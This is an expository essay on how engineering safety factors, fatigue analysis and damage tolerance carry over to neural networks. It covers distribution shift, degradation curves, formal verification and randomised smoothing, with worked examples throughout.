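Multiplying by *F*en assumes that water shortens every component's life by the same factor. In one set of tests, grinding the surface of stainless steel rods shortened their lives by a factor of 1.7 in air, and water shortened the lives of polished rods by a factor of 3.62. If the two effects multiplied, ground rods in water would have lasted about a sixth as long as polished rods in air. They lasted about a fifth as long, because water shortened the lives of ground rods by a factor of only 2.9, so multiplying was slightly too cautious in these tests. Research continues, and the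 INCEFA-SCALE Consortium's *INCEFA SCALE Compendium Advanced Research and Integrated Findings on Environmentally Assisted Fatigue* (2026) includes the hypothesis that the effects of hardening, water and surface roughness do not multiply in pressurized-water reactors.

### Adding up the damage

A fatigue curve gives the life at one constant level of load, but a real component meets many levels. Miner's rule, the usual way of combining them, treats each cycle as using up a fixed share of the component's life. If the curve allows *N*ᵢ cycles at level *i* and the component goes through *n*ᵢ of them, the usage is

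*U* = *n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + …

Section III requires *U* to be no more than 1 at every location. Suppose the curve allows a nozzle 5,000 large cycles or 50,000 smaller ones, and the nozzle will go through 1,000 large cycles and 20,000 smaller ones. The large cycles use 0.2 of its life and the smaller ones 0.4, for a total of 0.6, so the nozzle passes. If hot water halves the number of cycles allowed at both levels, *F*en is 2, the usage becomes 1.2, and the nozzle fails. The designer would have to reduce the stresses, plan for fewer cycles or justify a smaller *F*en with a more detailed analysis.

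Real stress records are usually too irregular to sort by eye into large and small cycles, so engineers use rainflow counting, which matches peaks and troughs to make complete cycles. *FLOAT* (2026), a study of towers for floating wind turbines, combines it with Miner's rule. It simulates the tower in each set of sea and wind conditions, calculates the damage, and weights it by how often those conditions are expected to occur. A network's overall failure rate across fog and clear air is a weighted sum of the same form.

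The wind-turbine calculation also shows that an error in the estimated load causes a larger error in the estimated damage. On its fatigue curve, damage per cycle rises with the third power of the stress for large cycles and with the fifth power for small ones. If the real stresses are 10% higher than the designer assumed, each large cycle does about 33% more damage and each small one about 61% more.

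Designers can add a real margin by requiring a calculated life longer than the service life. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) uses a ratio of 3 for some parts of a structure meant to serve 40 years. Those parts have a calculated life of 120 years and should have used a third of it by the end of service. Designers apply such a ratio after estimating the component's life, whereas they need most or all of the ASME factor of 20 to make that estimate.

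### The order of the loads

Miner's rule gives the nozzle a usage of 0.6 regardless of when the large cycles occur. In experiments on one common stainless steel, however, large strains followed by small ones did more damage than the reverse, and cut life at the small strains by a factor of 2 to 4.

According to the 2014 NRC draft, cracks about a hundredth of a millimetre long form early in a specimen's life even at low stress, but they never get much bigger if the stress stays low. A few large cycles can push them past a depth of roughly 0.15 to 0.25 mm, after which even low stress keeps them growing. A designer who looked only at the constant-load curve would wrongly count those later small cycles as harmless.

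Finland's technical research centre, VTT, tested two stainless steels with a repeating block of 50 randomly sized load cycles. After the researchers converted the varied loads to an equivalent constant load, the fatigue lives were 2.4 to 5.2 times shorter than in constant-load tests. The reanalysis had allowed for a factor of at most 2. The researchers attributed the difference to the shape of the load cycle and the method of conversion. If they are wrong, the allowance is too small, at least for these steels.

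A large load can also make a part last longer, which misled de Havilland when it tested the Comet, the first jet airliner. Before the aircraft went into service, a test section of the cabin survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean after no more than 1,300 flights each, killing 56 people. Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin split at the corner of a window after about 3,000 flights, real and simulated. The earlier test section had lasted much longer partly because de Havilland had first loaded it well beyond its working pressure. This overload stretched the metal at the window corners and left it compressed when the pressure was released, which held back later cracks. The cabins in service had not been overloaded in this way, so the test overestimated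 their fatigue life.

### Assuming that the crack is already there

The Comet's designers had relied on a safe-life approach. *Risk estimation for LCF crack initiation* (2013) describes this as finding the point of highest stress, reading the fatigue curve for the conditions there, and applying safety factors. If the calculated life is long enough, the part should leave service before it cracks. The Comet disasters led aircraft makers to test whole structures and to design them so that one broken part would not bring down the aircraft. But safe-life calculations still assume that the metal has no flaws at the start.

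In December 1969 an American F-111 fighter-bomber that had flown for only about 100 hours lost a wing in Nevada, and both crew members died. A steel fitting that held the wing had left the factory with a flaw more than 20 mm long, which inspectors had missed. Fatigue had barely enlarged the flaw before the fitting snapped. A fatigue curve for polished rods could not have predicted this, because a polished rod has used up most of its life by the time it develops a crack, even one much smaller than the fitting's original flaw.

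During the 1970s the US Air Force changed its requirements to damage tolerance. Designers had to assume that a new aircraft already contained cracks, and show either that inspectors would find them before they became dangerous or that they would grow too slowly to matter. The Air Force also proof-tested the F-111s at about −40 degrees, because the steel could tolerate only smaller cracks at that temperature. An aircraft that survived could not have a crack above a certain size in the parts under load. Engineers could then calculate how long a crack just below that size would take to become dangerous, and repeat the test before then.

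The calculation needs a measure of how severely a load strains the metal at the tip of a crack. For a crack of length 2*a* across a wide plate, this measure, called the stress intensity, is *K* = σ√(π*a*), where σ is the stress in the plate. The plate breaks when *K* reaches the toughness of the metal, *K*c, so the critical crack size is

*a*c = (1/π)(*K*c/σ)²

Below that size, each cycle lengthens the crack a little. The usual formula for the rate is the Paris law:

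d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

Δ*K* is the change in stress intensity during a cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each metal and environment. Δ*K* rises as a crack lengthens, so the crack grows faster and faster.

Suppose the stress in a steel plate swings between 0 and 150 MPa, the toughness is 60 MPa√m, *m* is 3 and *C* is 10⁻¹¹ (in metres per cycle). The critical crack is then about 102 mm long. If inspectors can reliably find a 10 mm crack, they have about 103,000 cycles to find it before it reaches the critical length. Growth from 51 to 102 mm takes only about 20,000 of those cycles.

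The owner must inspect often enough to catch the crack within those 103,000 cycles. Inspecting at one-third of that, about every 34,000 cycles, gives inspectors two chances to find it even if the timing is unlucky. If the crack is just too short to find at one inspection, it will be about 17 mm long at the next and 34 mm at the one after that. A third inspection would come too late, because the plate would be breaking at about that time. If the stress turns out to be 20% higher than expected, the growth time falls to about 54,000 cycles, and inspectors still have one chance.

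The method requires a good estimate of how fast a crack grows once it exists, but not of when the crack will start, which is the hardest part of fatigue to predict. The environment can also make the growth estimate wrong. Chopra and Shack reported that in oxygen-rich hot water, cracks deeper than a tenth of a millimetre in carbon and low-alloy steels grew about ten times as fast as in air. If the crack in the plate sped up that much, it would grow from 10 mm to the critical size in about 10,000 cycles, possibly between two inspections.

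Engineers can use safe-life and damage-tolerance calculations together. For example, *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) uses the Paris law to estimate how much of a specimen's total life was crack growth. Subtracting that from the total gives the time the crack took to start. Without the subtraction, an engineer could overestimate how long a part stays free of cracks.

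The inspection interval also depends on the probability of detection, which is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. If inspectors could reliably find only cracks of 20 mm or more in the plate, the growth time available for detection would shrink from 103,000 cycles to 59,000, and the interval from about 34,000 to 20,000. The interval depends on the probability of detection whether a person or a neural network reads the scan.

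Two inspections that each have a 90% chance of finding a crack leave a 1% risk of missing it only if the two misses are independent. A crack that is hard to see because of its angle or the shape of the weld may be just as hard to see next time. Inspectors at Duane Arnold missed the same crack in 1999 and 2005. Shortening the interval may not help them find a crack like that, and a different inspection method may work better.

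## Which parts of the structural reasoning apply to neural networks

Engineers who divide a steel's strength by 3.5, or a rod's fatigue life by 20, rely on assumptions they rarely need to state. They assume that different loads can be compared on one scale, that more load is never safer, and that a slightly larger load has only a slightly larger effect. They also assume that damage usually builds up gradually and leaves cracks that an inspector can find, and that laboratory samples are similar enough to the finished component for engineers to apply a known correction to the test results. Steel has exceptions to all of these assumptions, and engineers know most of them, but the exceptions are more common in neural networks and much harder to list.

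### Loads and their effects

Stresses in steel add up under ordinary loads, so an engineer can calculate the combined effect of two mild loads. Fog and glare have no common unit, and the size of the change in an image's pixels is a poor substitute because changes of the same size can have very different effects. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares random noise with the smallest change that switches the answer of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). For an input of *d* numbers, random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as that smallest change to switch the answer. The proof assumes that the boundary between categories does not curve too sharply, and the result closely matched the behaviour of the deep networks tested.

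Each picture is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, where a boundary separates "stop sign" from "something else". The smallest harmful change moves the picture straight towards that boundary, while a random change moves it almost entirely parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√*d* of the change's length pointing towards it.

A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so √*d* is about 388. Suppose a network's answer stays the same until random noise reaches a typical size of 20% of the full brightness range, which would make the picture very grainy. A well-chosen change with a typical size of 0.05% of the range could then switch the answer. An engineer who tested only with noise would overestimate the failure load by a factor of almost 400.

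An attacker could look for such a change, but accidental changes are not pure noise either. Fawzi and colleagues also calculated how large the worst change must be to cause harm when it is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions. It must be about 10 times the smallest harmful change, or 0.5% of the brightness range in this example. A new lens or a different kind of image compression alters pictures systematically, so it could plausibly do more harm than noise of the same size, but a noise test would not show how much more.

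A proof test relies on the assumption that more load is never safer, so a vessel that holds at 2.6 MPa does not also need a test at 2.0 MPa. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists make the same assumption when they treat every dose below a limit as safe, but debate possible exceptions, in which a low dose does more of a particular harm than a higher one. The assumption can also fail for networks. According to *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022), many distribution shifts have no effect on a given network and some improve its performance. A network trained on pictures from a noisy camera might do worse with a better camera, because its training included no clean pictures. Passing a test in dense fog is therefore only weak evidence that a network will work in thin fog. Testing the same network in thin fog as well is easy, because the first test did not damage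 it.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* that no meaningful measure could make small changes correspond to small effects in computing. For example, flipping one bit of an eight-bit number can change it by 1 or by 128. A neural network falls between a steel bar and these bits. Its internal scores usually vary smoothly with the input, but its answer switches abruptly when one score overtakes another. Engineers can sometimes prove a robustness radius, the size of input change within which the answer stays the same, but usually for only one picture at a time.

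### Attempts to define a margin

Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever compared their uses of safety factors, and proposed that they should. Clausen's thesis, *Is it safe?*, describes the paper's general concept, the "uncertainty function", which covers factors that multiply or divide and margins that add or subtract.

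Clausen and colleagues discuss the problem of countervailing risk, in which a precaution against one danger increases another. This matters more for a neural network than for most pressure vessels. Thickening a vessel's wall mainly costs money, but a car that brakes for anything resembling a pedestrian will sometimes brake hard for a shadow and risk being hit from behind.

A formula designed for machine learning came from Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and appears again in Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. In it, *h* is the trained network. The symbol θ stands for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as how common each category will be or which kinds of input will turn up. *R*(*h*, θ) is the network's risk in those conditions, meaning its average error, with costlier errors counting for more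 if the developers choose. *R*\*(θ) is the risk of the best model that developers could have built if they had known θ. They then try to limit one of two quantities:

max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R*\*(θ)

max over θ of [*R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. The table gives both for two imaginary networks that read stop signs. All the figures are invented, and the risks are in errors per thousand signs.

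| Condition (θ) | Best possible | Network A | A: ratio | A: difference | Network B | B: ratio | B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rain | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Fog | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 10 | 75 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Snow on the sign | 280 | 300 | 1.07 | 20 | 310 | 1.11 | 30 |
| Worst case | | | 2.0 | 20 | | 1.5 | 30 |

A developer who wants the lowest worst-case ratio would choose network B, and one who wants the lowest worst-case difference would choose A. Neither has to know how often it snows. This is the method's main advantage, because developers often don't know the operational profile. They do have to list the conditions, so the method still leaves out any kind of input that nobody thought of.

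Varshney's ratio also differs from a vessel's design margin because it compares a network with the best possible network, rather than comparing a load with what would break the vessel. Network A misreads 300 snowy signs in a thousand, yet its ratio in snow is an excellent 1.07, because no network could do much better. An engineer would therefore need to limit *R*(*h*, θ) separately, and might have to forbid driving in snow.

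*R*\*(θ) is also unknown in practice. A developer could estimate it by training a specialist network only on snowy signs. But a better specialist might exist, so the true *R*\* could be lower than the estimate and the true ratio higher.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety margin" for the difference between a network's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world. If a network is right on 99% of its training pictures and 92% of pictures from the road, the margin is 7 percentage points. The quantity is useful, but it is a loss of performance and not a reserve, so a large margin is bad. A poor network can still have a margin of zero if it is right 60% of the time in both places, and nobody can measure the margin before the network goes into service. A later survey, *Taxonomy of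 Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), calls the corresponding strategy "enhancing performance and robustness", which seems a better name.

None of these proposals includes a number based on a record of failures. Varshney does not specify how large the ratio or difference may be. Varshney and Alemzadeh give a limit of 5/4 for a related ratio, the risk of harm to a protected group divided by the risk to everyone else. They took it from the four-fifths rule in the study of discrimination, so it is a standard of fairness and has no bearing on how much worse a network may perform in fog. Nobody has a collection of failures, comparable to ASME's, for networks of a known type, trained in a known way and used in known conditions.

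Engineers can instead derive a number from the level of safety the whole system needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system in which a neural network detects runway signs. The method translates numerical targets from the system's safety assessment into performance requirements for the network. The paper leaves robustness for future work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they don't yet cover some kinds of error, including false detections. Engineers can use the method to work out how well the network must perform, but not to predict how much worse it will perform in service than in tests.

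### Whether a network can suffer fatigue

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, do not wear out. If the developers leave them fixed, the network will normally give the same answer to the same picture after a billion uses. The computer running it may fail, but engineers already have methods for that.

The number of exposures does grow. Suppose a network fails on one use in 100,000, and each failure is independent of the others. After 100,000 uses, the chance that it has failed at least once is about 63%. If the network is used *n*ᵢ times in condition *i* and fails with probability *p*ᵢ each time, the expected number of failures is

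*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …

This is Miner's rule with *p*ᵢ in place of 1/*N*ᵢ, but the total has a different meaning. A steel part may need replacing when its usage reaches 1. When the network's total reaches 1, there is still a 37% chance that it has never failed, and replacing it with a fresh copy would achieve nothing because use does not wear it out.

Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. A car that misreads a particular sign because of a sticker will probably misread it on every trip, and so will every other car with the same network. Even steel parts from one batch differ slightly, so they seldom all crack at the same time.

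Operating conditions can also come to differ from those in the training data. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained on images from the summer and used in winter, when more patients have the disease. Suppose it finds 90% of cases all year, and that 2% of patients have pneumonia in summer and 10% in winter. It will miss 2 cases per thousand patients in summer and 10 in winter, although neither the network nor the appearance of the disease has changed. The following summer, the figure will fall back to 2. Fatigue damage in steel does not reverse like this, so "ageing" is a poor description of the winter rise in missed cases.

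Damage tolerance transfers even less well, because a network approaching conditions in which it will fail has no equivalent of a crack. Its stated confidence is not a reliable warning sign, since Mohseni and colleagues note that networks can be wrong with high confidence after a distribution shift. Varshney explains that confidence commonly depends on how far an input is from the boundary between categories, and that the training method largely determines where this boundary lies in regions without training examples. Engineers can monitor a network for drift, but they have no equivalent of the Paris law for calculating how long they can safely wait between checks.

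### From the test set to the field

The adjustment factors in the fatigue curves are a better parallel, because a developer also has to convert a laboratory result, the error rate on test pictures, into an estimate of the error rate in the field. Unlike the steel, the network is the same in both settings, and only the inputs differ.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. They also cite a study which found that a sepsis-warning model used at hundreds of American hospitals performed substantially worse than its vendor had claimed. Even carefully imitating the original data may not prevent such a loss. Mohseni and colleagues describe a second test set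 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that researchers gathered from the same source by the same procedure. The results showed that even the best classifiers were highly sensitive to small details of how a test set was put together.

Conversions of this kind are routine in toxicology. Clausen and Cantwell describe how toxicologists start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by a series of labelled factors, commonly 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for unusually sensitive people. Further factors cover short studies, missing data and any other concerns the experts have.

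A developer could label the causes of a network's drop in performance in the same way. Suppose a network misses 2% of tumours in its developers' test and 12% at a new hospital. The factors below are invented for illustration.

| Cause | What differs at the new hospital | Factor on missed tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A different make of scanner | 1.5 |
| Site | Staff position patients differently | 1.25 |
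| Population | More patients have small tumours | 1.6 |
| Labelling | Biopsies reveal tumours that the doctors who labelled the test set had missed | 2.0 |
| Product | | 6.0 |

Multiplying the factors gives exactly the right total only because the numbers were chosen that way. Real causes can overlap. If staff position patients differently because the patients are frailer, site and population are partly the same cause, and multiplying counts the shared part twice. The original fatigue factors for size and surface finish overlapped similarly.

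Causes can also make each other worse. The new scanner alone would raise the miss rate from 2% to 3%, and the new patients alone would raise it to 3.2%. Multiplying the two effects gives 4.8%. But if the scanner blurs small tumours especially, and the new patients have more of them, the real figure might be 10%. The scanner then accounts for 1 percentage point of the increase if it is counted first, and 6.8 if the patients are counted first.

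Zhang and colleagues deal with this by averaging over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In the example, it assigns 3.9 points to the scanner and 4.1 to the patients, which add up to the full 8-point increase. The method requires developers to know which variables influence which others. Because it works by giving old cases more or less weight, it cannot assess a scanner whose pictures are unlike any in the old data.

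Cai and colleagues divide the loss differently, by first comparing only the kinds of people who are common in both states. With invented figures for the two middle steps, the model's error might rise from 30% for everyone in West Virginia to 32% for the people there whose kinds are common in both states, then to 36% for the same kinds of people in Maryland, and finally to 39% for everyone in Maryland. Of the 9 points lost, 2 would come from a larger share of difficult but familiar cases, 4 from a change in who has a job, and 3 from people unlike those in the training data. Developers can often reduce the first loss by giving the familiar cases more weight in training, but they will probably need new data from Maryland to reduce the other two. The researchers concede that the division between familiar and unfamiliar cases is somewhat arbitrary.

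Both methods explain a loss after someone has measured it, but a designer needs the factor beforehand. Borrowing a round number for that factor is risky. Clausen and Cantwell give the hypothetical example of a chemical that harms no rats at 4 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by the usual 10 gives a safe dose for people of 0.4. But the rat study in the example is imprecise, and people might be up to 13 times as sensitive as rats, so a cautious statistical calculation from the same data would support a limit of only about 0.15.

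A defensible factor for the tumour network must come from measured losses at many hospitals. If the developers picked 59 at random and measured each loss accurately, the largest loss would be a 95/95 bound for hospitals of that kind. The bound would apply to that network, with those weights, while the hospitals stayed much the same. Fatigue researchers could combine tests from many laboratories because one batch of carbon steel behaves much like another. It is an open question whether separately trained networks are similar enough for developers to do the same.

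## Measuring a network's margin against harsher inputs

Developers who can't use a safety factor derived from other networks have to measure their own network's margin. They can make its inputs steadily harsher until it fails, or try to prove that no input within some region changes its answer. They can also have it classify many noisy copies of the same picture and take the most common answer.

### Degradation curves

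A degradation curve plots a network's error rate against the severity of the damage to its inputs, as measured in an experiment like the fog test described earlier. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) shows the usual precautions. The researchers treated clean pictures as severity 0, damaged the same 10,000 small photographs at every severity, and never retrained the network on damaged ones. They also rescaled the pixel values exactly as in training, because a different rescaling would itself be a distribution shift, and its effect would be mixed with that of the damage.

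The table gives invented results for a network that reads stop signs, tested on 1,000 signs at each level of fog.

| Visibility | Errors per 1,000 signs |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 |
| 500 m | 2 |
| 300 m | 3 |
| 200 m | 4 |
| 150 m | 7 |
| 100 m | 20 |
| 70 m | 90 |
| 50 m | 300 |

If the developers can tolerate 10 errors per thousand, the failure load is somewhere between 150 and 100 metres of visibility. The curve's knee, where it turns sharply upward, is in the same range. A drop in visibility from 300 to 200 metres adds one error per thousand, whereas a drop from 100 to 70 metres adds 70 per thousand.

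An operating limit of 150 metres would be too optimistic, because seven errors in 1,000 signs could be a lucky result, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 13 per thousand. At 200 metres the bound is about 9 per thousand, which is just low enough. The car must also measure visibility, and if its sensor can read up to 25% too high, the car should stop relying on the network when the sensor reads 250 metres. That is roughly twice the visibility at which the network failed, so for fog alone the developers have something like a design margin and can explain its size.

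With that limit, five of the eight tests fall outside the operating domain, but they are still worth doing. Testers who stopped at 300 metres would have seen three errors and not known whether the knee was at 200 metres or 20. Because testing does not damage a network, testers can push it to complete failure and still ship it. The harsher tests also show what kind of mistakes to expect if fog thickens faster than the car can stop, which matters because missing signs and misreading them as speed limits require different safeguards.

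Published benchmarks are less useful for finding a knee. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used a standard set of 15 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, snow, blur and noise. They tested only at severity 3 because they considered 1 too weak and 5 too strong. One severity is enough to rank networks, but it gives only one point on each curve. A curve can also look too good if the network trained on the same artificial damage, because, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes, such training can lead a network to overfit to those effects.

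The limit of 250 metres applies to pictures that are otherwise clear. Suppose fog at that limit raises the error rate from 2 per thousand to 3, and motion blur alone raises it to 5. If the effects added up, the combined rate would be 6 per thousand. But blur might wipe out the faint edges that the fog had left, and the actual rate could be 40. The developers would then need a stricter fog limit at high speed, when blur is worse.

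Ten conditions make 45 pairs, which at five levels per condition gives 1,125 combinations. That is manageable compared with the ten million needed to test all ten conditions together. But testing only pairs would miss a problem that needs three conditions, just as engineers could miss the worst effect of hot water on steel, which needed five. Adding conditions also does not always make a test harder. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), networks that had learned to rely on a misleading clue did worse when that clue stopped working than under some combinations of other shifts.

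### Proving that an answer cannot change

Testers can't try every picture, because there are always others between the ones they have tried. Formal verification treats the network as a formula and tries to cover every input in a given region. The user supplies the network, the region and a condition that the output must meet. The tool either proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

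The simplest method uses interval bounds. Imagine a network that looks at two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The network's output is *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and it classifies a picture as a stop sign if *y* is positive. For this picture, *y* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible *h*₁ is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the highest possible *h*₂ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. So *y* is at least 0.1, and the answer stays the same for all of the infinitely many pictures in the region.

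If the pixels may change by 0.15, the same calculation gives a lowest *h*₁ of 0.35 and a highest *h*₂ of 0.5. The bound on *y* is then −0.15, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. It fails because the calculation combined the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, and no single picture produces both. Better tools split the problem into cases and keep track of the formulas. When *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the output simplifies to *x*₁, which is at least 0.45. When *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₂ is zero and *y* equals *h*₁, which is at least 0.35. Both cases are safe, so the proof succeeds. For this picture, interval bounds can prove a robustness radius of just under 0.12, while the true radius is about 0.27.

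Each extra neuron can double the number of cases an exact proof must check, so these proofs can take far too long. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method that uses a bound on how much the network can amplify any change to its input. If the winning score leads by 2, and a change of size 1 can shrink that lead by at most 4, then no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. This takes only one run of the network, but the bound has to hold for every input, so the method often guarantees the answer only against small changes.

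### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bounds and case-splitting of the kind described above. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its success varied a lot between kinds of network.

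| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |

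A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its problems are. The photo classifier is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, yet the tool left more than a third of their problems unsettled. The competition deliberately leaves out many easy problems, so these shares don't apply to ordinary pictures.

The collision networks are the most encouraging case, because the properties cover whole ranges of flight conditions and not just the surroundings of one example. Early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The three best tools now settle each problem within about two minutes. That fits the view of Mohseni and colleagues that completely verifying an operating domain is infeasible for images, but that simple networks with a few sensor readings are much easier to verify.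 The traffic signs are the least encouraging case. No tool proved any sign safe when the pixels could change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels out of 255, and all 36 of the winner's results were counterexamples.

Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but it then makes more ordinary mistakes. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one such network was right 83.5% of the time, and provably stayed right on 66.0% of pictures when each pixel could change by up to 2 levels. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels, about 3% of the brightness range, was right only 57.2% of the time, and provably stayed right on 35.5% of pictures under changes of that size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that many earlier results of this kind were substantially inflated because researchers had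 tuned their training on the test pictures.

The tools have bugs. Eight of the 13 returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner had one such result and another leading tool had 94. A false proof is hard to catch unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported only 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so mistakes could easily have gone unnoticed. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, which would help a great deal in a safety case.

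### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common class. If the picture changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the share of copies assigned to each class can't change much.

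Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius within which the vote cannot change as

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

A share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(*p*). If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −2.33, and *R* is about 1.16.

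The radius is a length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A radius of 1.16 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, but not two, because that change would have a length of 1.41. If a change of length 1.16 is spread evenly over the picture, each value changes by 0.3% of the brightness range, which is less than one level in an ordinary image file.

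Nobody knows *p*A exactly, so the program has to use a cautious estimate from the votes. Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on *p*A is the value for which a unanimous vote would have a probability of 0.001:

*p*A = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

If *p*B is taken as 1 − *p*A, the radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. A perfect result would give about 2.5σ from 1,000 copies and only about 4.3σ from a million. Researchers still commonly use 100,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). More noise increases the radius only if the network can still recognise the pictures, which are already very grainy at σ = 0.5.

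The method works with almost any network, including ones far too big for formal verification. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, so the finished product has to take the vote too, and a car can't run a network 100,000 times for every camera image.

Cullen and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that a certified answer may be wrong. This also applies to proofs that an answer stays constant. A classifier that called everything a stop sign would get a certificate for every picture. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also get one. Developers can exclude certificates for wrong answers when they test on labelled data, but not in service, where they have no labels.

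### From pixels to weather

The main objection to a radius in pixel values is that it has little to do with rain or a new sensor. If dusk darkens every value in that 224-pixel picture by 10% of the range, the length of the change is about 39, more than 30 times the radius of 1.16, yet a driver would still recognise the sign. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which improves on earlier training methods, concedes that high certified accuracy doesn't generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. It also doesn't guarantee robustness to the same small changes after a strong distribution shift, so certificates for the old camera's pictures may be of little use with a new camera.

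A much larger radius would not solve the problem. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out that a region large enough to include the view from a turned camera also includes many pictures that no camera could take, which makes the bounds too loose for the tool to prove anything. They instead describe the change by its physical cause. For a flat object such as a road sign, geometry gives each pixel's value as a function of the camera's angle. Their method calculates upper and lower bounds on each pixel over a range of angles and passes them to a verifier, so the region has one dimension instead of thousands. The method exposed weaknesses in some of the competition's networks and in a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible. It assumes a flat scene, a known lens and nothing blocking the view.

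VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools, includes camera-movement problems, and the best tools solved 99 out of 100. But the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, far smaller than those caused by a car's vibration.

Blur from a known sensor is a better case. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, the manufacturer supplied a formula for how the sensor blurs a hot spot. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the formula, checked that the network's errors were smaller than the sensor's own noise, and attached it to the front of the detector. The verifier could then work with the spot's position, spread and brightness.

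Rain has no such formula. Researchers can train a network to imitate examples of a shift, but then the proof covers only the imitation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tries to verify classifiers this way. For pictures that slant sideways, it reports proofs for 76 of 100 pictures at a strength of 0.1, but for only 4 at 0.2. Robustness seems to fall sharply between those strengths, although the tool had 20 minutes per picture and may have failed to reach a verdict on some of the other 96.

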